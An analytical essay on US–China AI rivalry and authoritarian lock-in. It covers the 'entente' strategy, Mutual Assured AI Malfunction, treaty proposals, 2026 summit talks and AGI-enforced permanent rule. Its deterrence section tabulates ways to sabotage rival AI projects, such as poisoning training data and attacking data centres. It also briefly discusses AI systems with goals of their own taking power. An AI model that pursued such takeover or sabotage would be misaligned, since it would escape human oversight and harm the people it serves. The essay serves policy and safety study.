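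Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes AI-enabled totalitarianism as possibly the default outcome within China. Amodei opposes selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, because China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and those years are probably the critical ones. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A coalition with a big enough lead could then contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI.

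Amodei would not be satisfied with a stable balance in which neither AI power could defeat the other. Each could still repress its own people, he writes, and they would have no powerful AI with which to defend themselves. He also suggests that autocracy may become unacceptable once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. He does not call for overthrowing the Party, and he does not explain how a foreign coalition could limit what police do in Chinese cities.

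In May 2026 Anthropic took a similar position in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, expressing hope that democracies can secure a "commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a neck-and-neck race. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policies it recommends.

The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente a delusion in 2024, arguing that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so everyone would lose whichever side built it first. Amodei answers in the 2026 essay that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. That works only if the leading companies slow down, but they are also racing one another.

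*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange to justify American weapons by China's system of government when Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are most likely to suffer from it. A government can be brutal at home without planning to attack anyone. Amodei, however, worries that a country with a large enough lead could dominate the others, leaving them dependent on its good intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether winning the race would bring that much power.

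### Reform or siege

A lead could put pressure on the Party by reviving the comparison that demoralised Soviet officials. Amodei thinks powerful AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. The average American income is now about six times the Chinese average at market exchange rates. If the American economy grew by 15% a year for a decade and China's by 5%, the gap would widen to about 15 times. Officials in Shanghai would have much more reason to doubt their system than they do today, especially if American hospitals could cure diseases that Chinese ones could not.

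But the gap might not become so wide. Chinese companies have continued to get American chips and to learn from American models, and a new medicine is hard to keep secret. China can also offer other countries its own AI. Qwen models have already been downloaded billions of times, and a government that can use a good Chinese model for free has less reason to join a coalition that requires it to promote democracy. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. That is close to an official reply to the entente, although Li did not mention it by name.

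The Party has also had years of notice, because Amodei published the plan long before any coalition had a decisive lead. Beijing can use the time to tighten control. In the model of foreign threats by Di Lonardo and colleagues, a ruler hires more police when opponents have foreign backing. An AI adviser for dissidents that the government could not block would be that kind of backing. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, can also support his warnings about "hostile forces" by citing a proposal from the chief executive of a leading American AI company to degrade autocracies from within.

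The language can also alienate people who might otherwise sympathise with democracy. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and gave Anthropic's statements about China as one of his reasons.

The strategies in Amodei's two essays would give China's leaders different incentives. Under the 2024 bargain, they could stop competing, accept the benefits and hope to stay in office. If autocracy itself is unacceptable, as in the other essay, they would expect to lose power whatever they conceded, so they would have little reason to concede anything. Gorbachev began reforming because he thought the Party would survive it. A democratic coalition that wanted a Chinese leader to do the same would probably have to make reform look safe, which is difficult while its intelligence services are trying to undermine the Chinese government.

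### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect China to resist an American bid for dominance long before it succeeds. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence because the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so the state would sabotage the project first. If each power knows the other would do this, neither should try to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

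A state could begin quietly and escalate if that failed.

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and break into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data, or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike the data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attack or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

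MAIM does not require the two powers to be equally good at AI. China needs only enough spies, hackers and missiles to ruin an American project. Hendrycks and colleagues think ruining one is easy, because a large data centre is visible from space and hard to protect. Building the data centre underground might take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and an insider could still damage it.

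They also want to make the standoff safer. The powers would tell each other how they might escalate, keep data centres away from cities, and promise not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Inspections would help each side distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI. An AI system might one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, keeping the rest secret.

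Critics doubt that sabotage would remain so easy. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking, deterrence would depend on threats to fire missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to a rival state. The expected harm is 20, so covert sabotage that is sure to work is worthwhile if it does the rival only 5 units of harm. If better security reduces the chance of success to one in five, sabotage prevents only 4 units of expected harm and is no longer worthwhile. A missile strike might still work, but if the risk of war raises its expected harm to the rival to 60, the rival should strike only once the chance of disaster exceeds 60%. It would therefore wait, and then attack during a crisis when it had very little time to check its facts.

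Detection is another problem. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress towards superintelligence, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They had argued that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They had also partly anticipated the worry about fortified projects, arguing that a state could threaten something else its rival valued. Such threats make deterrence harder to escape, but also make a dispute over a data centre more likely to become a war.

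They insist they are describing a situation that is already emerging and not urging anyone to attack. But they also recommend that states expand their ability to sabotage AI projects.

### What deterrence would leave alone

MAIM would restrain an authoritarian power abroad while leaving it largely free at home, because rivals would sabotage a bid for world dominance but not software that reads citizens' messages. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare everyday AI services from sabotage, and China's censored chatbots and city surveillance platforms resemble those services much more than they resemble a secret superintelligence project.

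The paper mentions only in passing the danger that an "unshakable totalitarian regime" might follow if one state achieved a monopoly on power. It treats China as a partner in keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, and does not discuss changing China's government.

MAIM would also protect the Party from Amodei's strategy. If Beijing can ruin any American project that threatens to produce a large lead, the coalition never gets the superiority it needs in order to bargain. An American government would have to choose between accepting that veto and trying to escape it by fortifying its data centres.

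For people under authoritarian rule, the strategy's clearest benefit is that postponing superintelligence through a standoff might also postpone the AI a ruler would need to replace soldiers and officials.

But Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that economic growth will lead to détente, and that the powers will then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. If the Party still governed China then, it would receive its share without having changed how it rules. For anyone worried about entrenchment, this success could be worse than the standoff.

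One of their ideas is to give every citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or rent out. This would reduce the danger, because people whose jobs had been automated could withhold computing power as workers can now withhold their labour. But an autocrat would have little reason to adopt the idea, since a ruler who feared strikes would not want citizens to have this leverage.

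A constant threat of sabotage could also make the regime more repressive towards its own experts. The paper describes states recruiting or extorting insiders and collecting information on scientists' work. Beijing already restricts AI researchers' travel, and a doctrine that treats each of them as a possible saboteur would give it a reason to watch them far more closely. That surveillance would fall on some of the people best placed to notice or obstruct a plan to automate the police.

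### Limits that both governments accept

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, proposed a detailed treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, far fewer than developers already use to train leading models. Members would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They would also prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

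Most of the proposal concerns verification, because it is designed for two governments that do not trust each other. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were and what they were being used for. China would therefore have to declare hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips whose existence it has strong reasons to deny, and the United States would have to admit inspectors to its companies' most valuable buildings.

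Such a limit would remove most of America's advantage in training. At ordinary efficiency, Huawei's Horinger data centre could complete the largest permitted run in about nine hours, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 could do it in about 40 minutes. China would no longer need to fear that America would soon pull far ahead, which is one reason Beijing might accept a limit and many people in Washington would not.

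Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt unrealistic. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that each side would keep working in secret because it expected the other to cheat. Amodei is also sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he thinks it might work for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want bioterrorism. The institute concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist. Its answer to cheating is close to MAIM, since members could take protective action against a state that seemed to be building superintelligence.

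Official talks are much more modest. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). President Trump dislikes the term "AI", so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), kept the usual term. Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

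In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

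After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The US had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting.

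Even a strict version of the military understanding might do little to protect Chinese protesters. It concerns major military operations, so a government could describe drones over a city square as policing. One loyal officer's approval of the operation would also satisfy the understanding.

### Less fear, more recognition

An agreement could weaken one of the Party's excuses for repression. If American and Chinese officials regularly compared safety tests, Chen would find it harder to portray all American AI as a weapon. Beijing might also let more of its researchers travel, because it would need them at the talks. A limit on training would delay the AI that a ruler needs to replace soldiers. MAIM might do the same, but it relies on a constant threat of sabotage.

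An agreement to restrict AI development would not reduce the surveillance that China already has. China would have to register the roughly 2,400 H100 chips needed to read every citizen's messages, but inspectors would only check whether anyone was training a forbidden model, so the police could keep using the chips for surveillance. The ban on dangerous research would even require the Chinese state to monitor its AI scientists. Verifying compliance with that ban also tends to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would take an enormous risk.

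Summits also give a regime recognition. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chinese television can use footage of such moments to show that the world's other great power treats Xi as an equal. A treaty that made the Party jointly responsible for the world's most dangerous technology would give it much more recognition. A foreign government that depended on the Party to enforce the treaty might also hesitate to support the Party's opponents.

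The Cold War is a mixed precedent. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western governments accepted Europe's existing borders, which Moscow had wanted for years. In return, the Soviet bloc signed commitments on human rights that it did not intend to keep. The following year, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to monitor those commitments, and Charter 77 soon did something similar in Czechoslovakia. The authorities jailed many of these dissidents, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982. In East Germany, détente led the Stasi to recruit more informers. Yet by the end of 1989, some of the Czechoslovak dissidents were leading their country.

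The AI talks contain nothing like the Helsinki promises on human rights. Amodei thinks mass surveillance with powerful AI could in some cases be a crime against humanity, and he proposes a taboo against it. That taboo might play a similar role to the Helsinki promises, but Beijing would probably see it as an attack on the Party, and American negotiators who insisted on it could lose the alert channel and the testing exchange.

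## Whether one of two powers could lock in its rule, and what that means for values

By the end of 1989, Czechoslovakia was led by dissidents who had outlasted a government that its own officials no longer wanted to defend. AI systems running a government might never stop defending it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to build one.

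### From stored values to a permanent institution

The argument begins with how an institution could preserve its founder's views. A constitution preserves its authors' words, but after they die they can't explain how it applies to something they never imagined. An AI system that had learned a founder's views in detail could answer such questions, and engineers could store exact copies of it. Digital storage sometimes fails, so the institution would keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt between checks, the chance that most copies are corrupt at once is about one in 3,400 with three copies and one in 100,000 with five. This works only if the copies fail independently, so they would have to be far enough apart that no single earthquake or bomb could destroy them all.

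The institution also needs AI that will act on the stored values. Developers cannot yet guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough. The institution could also ban every competing system, so its own AI could be slow, expensive and thoroughly inspected.

AI that works in the world has to keep learning, and learning might gradually change its goals. To correct this drift, the institution could regularly replace its working systems with fresh copies of the original. Before an important decision, it could start many copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, and have them vote. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep its systems away from that argument. In an extreme case, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress.

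The remaining threat is disruption from outside. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have roughly a one in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century, and AI does not need harvests or catch diseases. Human opponents would face loyal AI systems that far outnumbered them, and the institution could even assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 1.4 billion people around the clock would cost about $120 trillion a year, more than the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and a 300-fold fall would cut the annual cost to about $400 billion. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival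 power or escaping into space.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing values and preventing disruption, and less sure that AI could be made and kept loyal. They find stability for millions of years on Earth easiest to defend, because a society willing to stagnate could achieve it. They give at least a 20% chance that a society lasting trillions of years is feasible.

### What a second power changes

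The last step assumes that the institution has "uncontested military and economic dominance", which neither of two rival powers has. The other power already has the weapons, industry and independent AI that the institution was supposed to keep from everyone else, and the institution cannot watch that power's population. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention among the things that have brought down states, but they argue that a world government would remove this danger.

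A rival also weakens the earlier steps. If thorough inspection delays each new model by a year, a power that inspects its AI will always be a year behind one that doesn't. Halting technological progress to prevent drift would be even more dangerous. The rival could also feed the institution's AI the information most likely to change its goals.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky identifies competition between societies as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He suggests that this competition could still end if one society gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* has a very similar list: world government, strong multilateral coordination and strong defensive advantage. Two powers could last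 indefinitely side by side only with an agreement or a defensive advantage, because an overwhelming lead or a world government would leave only one power.

### How one country could keep its share

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a single country could use AGI to lock in its own rule at home. In his account, that rule would last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or if it "was able to stably retain a share of global power", which would not require defeating its rival.

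One of the two powers could lock in its rule under defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory or power is much easier than taking it. Nuclear weapons already have this effect, even though they protect nothing directly. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them, and AI might find such ways faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a very effective missile defence could let a nuclear power strike first without fear of retaliation. It adds that cheap drone swarms may favour attackers.

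Space might favour defenders more reliably. An attacker would have to cross light years in view of the defender, who could surround a star system with dust that would destroy any ship travelling near the speed of light. MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be defence-dominant, and a reader commenting on a talk by Carlsmith put the chance at perhaps 80%. These are guesses based on physics, since nobody has fought such a war. Even if they are right, the advantage would not help a regime that fell before it had settled another star.

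The two powers could instead sign a treaty and have AI enforce it. Each country would build its military and police AI to obey the treaty, and each would check that the other had done so. The treaty could bind both governments even after both regretted signing it. Verification would be hard, because an inspection close enough to prove what a rival's military AI would do might also expose that AI's weaknesses. But both sides would gain a lot, since neither could start a war and both could stop spending money to prepare for one.

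The terms of an AI-enforced treaty would matter a great deal to people living under the authoritarian power. Beijing has long insisted that states should not interfere in one another's internal affairs. If the treaty included that principle, a future American government could not help Chinese dissidents even if its voters wanted it to. If the treaty guaranteed a right to emigrate, that right would be far stronger than anything in the Helsinki Final Act, because the police robots at the border would have to let people leave. An autocrat would have good reason to demand non-interference and refuse the right to emigrate.

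The world might not have two powers for long enough to need such a treaty. MacAskill expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than all others if AI greatly accelerates research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates why with two economies on the same accelerating path, one slightly ahead of the other. If an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to *t*², and the leader is one unit of time ahead, the leader is 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2. Real growth might follow a much gentler curve. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. An authoritarian regime that was secure at home would then be at the mercy of that project, unless the regime controlled it.

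### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could lock in power in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to keep power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their lives faster than they aged.

Whether such a regime lasts for ever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. The chance of surviving several periods is the chance of surviving the first, multiplied by the chance of surviving the second, and so on. With risks of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and continued halving, that is

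0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

| Risk in successive periods | Survive 10 periods | Survive 100 periods | Survive a million periods | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 74% | 59% | 24% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk in each period is 10% divided by the number of the period. This risk approaches zero, but every such regime still eventually falls. A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, gives the general rule that a regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its risks over all time have a finite sum. The halving risks add up to 20%, whereas the sum of the risks in the middle row grows without limit.

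If each period is also twice as long as the last, as in MacAskill's example, the yearly risk falls from about 1% to 0.26% and then to 0.06%. The third period would begin after only 30 years. At that point, the regime would have a better than even chance of surviving another thousand years, even if the yearly risk never fell further.

A democratic rival could keep an authoritarian regime from becoming permanent just by remaining a small threat to it. Suppose the rival has a 0.1% chance of ending the regime each year, that chance never falls, and the regime eliminates every other risk. The regime then has an even chance of lasting about 700 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Its eventual end would do little for the nearly thirty generations who might live under it first.

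The halving is an assumption. MacAskill expects something like it because leaders can use power in one period to make themselves more secure in the next. The Soviet Communist Party had more than seventy years to do this and still lost power.

### The Soviet checks after advanced AI

Succession would be one of the easier checks to remove, since AI could carry on a dead ruler's goals and medicine might stop rulers from ageing. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AGI to imitate him and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind might fight one another, because people want many things for themselves. AI that served Stalin's goals without having his personal ambitions would avoid this problem. Ending ageing would achieve less on its own. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues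 cite, it would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power before old age kills them.

Elite defection would also stop mattering if AI stayed loyal and did all the essential work, including the engineers'.

The comparison with richer countries demoralised Soviet officials who could act on their doubts. Under an automated regime, people might envy a democratic rival just as much, but the government would no longer need their work or their obedience. Only the doubts of the ruler and whoever else controlled the AI would still matter. MacAskill points out that a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. He also thinks a dictatorship with advanced AI could shape the preferences of future generations so that they sincerely supported it and it did not need to watch them.

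The fear of falling behind is harder to remove, because it comes from the rival's strength, but it might no longer lead to reform. Gorbachev loosened controls partly because the Soviet economy needed people to show more initiative and speak more openly about problems. A ruler whose AI did the research could respond to the same lag by building more data centres and power stations, without giving people more freedom. Isolation would also do less harm than in Caplan's argument, since the country could generate many new ideas itself. And if defence were strong enough, falling behind would not be very dangerous.

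A democratic rival could still endanger such a regime by attacking or sabotaging it, but it would have much less influence simply by being a better place to live.

### Doubts about the argument

The case for lock-in depends on someone solving the problem of making AI reliably pursue the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if people keep building more capable AI without solving this problem, AI systems with goals of their own will probably end up ruling. That would remove the dictator without benefiting the dictator's subjects. A cautious ruler could instead stop at AI that is useful but not trusted, and keep human soldiers, but that regime could still fall in the same ways as past regimes.

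Veitch expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because automation will leave them with more redundant and disaffected citizens, and partly because competition for technological leadership will expose them to the booms and busts of the world economy. Mass unemployment could threaten a government that relied on human police, because some of their relatives would be out of work. It would be much less of a threat once machines had replaced the police too. If Veitch is right about the discontent, the most dangerous time for a regime would be the years in which AI had taken many ordinary jobs but could not yet control a crowd.

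New technology could also undo a regime's progress. Suppose the risk of losing power halves each period, as before, but an unforeseen invention pushes it back up to 10% after every fifth period. The regime would have about a 13% chance of surviving 50 periods and no chance of surviving for ever. MacAskill replies that inventions will eventually run out, since a society can reach "technological maturity", when it has discovered essentially everything it could. Nobody knows how far off that is. A regime with a technologically advanced rival could not bring the end of invention closer by banning research.

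Sabotage may be the most practical objection to lock-in when two powers each have reason to interfere in the other's AI projects. In discussing destructive threats, Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty, because a hack might do far more damage where power is centralised. A rival would do best to strike before the regime stored its original AI. Error correction would then preserve any flaw the rival had hidden in that system, and each reset would restore it.

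Some people doubt that anyone can say much about such long periods. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of MacAskill's earlier book on the subject, calls it contentious to claim that societies are malleable early on and rigid later. Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously but describes it as a weak point in his account of why this century matters, and says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it. Human institutions have existed for only a few thousand years, so their record can't settle a claim about millions of years. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then stays in one slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval need not continue, but not that history has a stable state to settle into. MacAskill estimates that this century will reduce the variance in how good the future might be by only about a third, which would leave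 most of it undecided.

### A half-locked world

Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as an event after which every powerful actor holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others. If one of two powers locked in its rule and the other stayed open, this would not count as global value lock-in, because the open power could still adopt different values.

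| | Wholly open | One of two powers locked in | Wholly locked in by an autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under permanent rule | None | 1.4 billion if the power is China, and more if it has client states | Everyone |
| Resources in space | Later generations can still decide who gets them | The regime keeps whatever it claims early | The regime owns everything |
| Trade between value systems | Possible among many groups | Possible between the two powers | Nobody is left to trade with |
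| Persuasion | Can change any society | Can change the open power, but probably not the other | Can change only the ruler, if anyone |
| Pressure to copy an autocracy | Varies with the rivals of the day | Constant | No independent country is left to feel it |

About one person in six lives in China today, but over the long run that share would depend more on who settled space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Sun emits enough energy in a minute to send ten billion one-kilogram probes towards other galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. Each could carry the information and machinery to start a settlement. If the two powers divided the reachable stars equally and filled them equally, half of the people born there would live under the locked-in regime. The power that started first might take far more than half without fighting anyone, and a few years' lead in AI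 could decide which power started first.

If one power locked in its rule over half of reachable space, how much would be lost depends on what makes a future good. Suppose a free civilisation throughout that space would be worth 100. If value grows in proportion to resources, the divided future is worth 50 when life under the regime is neither good nor bad, and 0 when the regime's half is as bad as the free half is good. But a civilisation might be able to achieve nearly everything worthwhile with a small share of the resources. The free half alone might then be worth almost 100, although its success would not help the people in the other half. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, examines many such moral views and recommends being highly uncertain about which is right.

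Both powers could gain from trade if they wanted different things. A regime that cared mainly about its territory on Earth and its place in history might give up distant galaxies for little in return, or let people emigrate in exchange for resources. The powers would have much less to bargain over if each wanted as much of everything as it could get. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats. An autocracy could demand resources from a democracy by threatening to mistreat its own citizens, and the threat would work only because the democracy cared about them. On some moral views, bad outcomes weigh so heavily that carrying out a few threats could cancel most of the future's value.

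Persuasion would probably run mainly from a locked-in regime to the open power, because the regime could train its AI to recognise and avoid unwelcome arguments, while the open power would still hear the regime's. But MacAskill notes that defence dominance alone would not stop ideas from crossing the border. A dictator who had locked in personal power but no particular doctrine might someday change their mind.

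If only one power locks in its rule, the other may also do so eventually. Karnofsky observes that an open society keeps getting new chances to lock itself in and may never reopen once it does. If the open power had a 1% chance each century of locking itself in, its chance of doing so within 10,000 years would be 63%.

One way to resist this would be to make openness hard to remove. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could be changed only in ways people endorse, such as by voting or after moral reflection. This would use some of the same techniques as a dictatorship's lock-in, so the details would need great care. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) favors adapting liberal societies' existing institutions over inventing radically new ones. The American Constitution is a modest precedent, since it has preserved some of its framers' values for more than two centuries while letting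 later generations amend it.

### Pressure to copy the rival

A democracy facing a permanent autocracy would always have reasons to imitate it. If automated armies react faster than human ones, the democracy would need them too, and whoever controlled them could use them at home. The democracy might also spy on its own citizens to find foreign agents, or limit what they could read to keep out the rival's propaganda. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the general problem as a race to the bottom, in which the least scrupulous countries grow fastest and the others lower their standards to keep up.

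Sania and colleagues found that the features of AI systems that help authoritarianism, such as merged databases and weak oversight, do not necessarily depend on advanced or accurate AI. Any government, including a democracy, can acquire these features gradually as it adds security measures.

Rivalry sometimes gives a country a reason to live up to its principles. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court in Brown v. Board of Education, the case that would end legal segregation in schools, that racial discrimination was supplying material for Communist propaganda. The United States was competing for the good opinion of other countries, so it had something to gain from ending segregation. It would have less to gain from such changes if both powers' positions were permanent and no third country's choice could affect them.

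### Whether two value systems are enough

Two surviving value systems are better than one if the main danger is that everybody makes the same mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when only a few people hold power, the best moral views are less likely to be among those represented. Suppose each independent group with power has a 5% chance of holding the best views. The chance that at least one group holds them is then 5% with one group, just under 10% with two, and 64% with 20. Going from one power to two is therefore a small improvement if a single ruler or a small elite controls each power.

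The outlook is better, it seems, if one of the two powers is a real democracy, because a democracy contains many groups that can own property, argue and trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a very small minority with good values might achieve a lot through trade, and they consider minorities as small as one person in a million, which would be about 340 people in a country the size of the United States. The variety of values in the world may depend more on whether the democratic power stays open internally than on whether there are one or two powers.

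Rival value systems also might not survive competition with each other. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short summary of his argument, asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would bring back natural selection. Robin Hanson makes a related criticism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, saying that MacAskill confuses an immortal power taking over the world with decentralised competition making the fittest values the most common. Karnofsky fears that unrestrained military competition might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources. Two powers in that sort of contest could each end up abandoning the values they had set out to defend.

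If defence were strong enough that neither power could conquer the other, each could spend its resources on things other than winning. A democracy could then keep its values without matching every move its rival made, but an autocratic rival would be just as secure.
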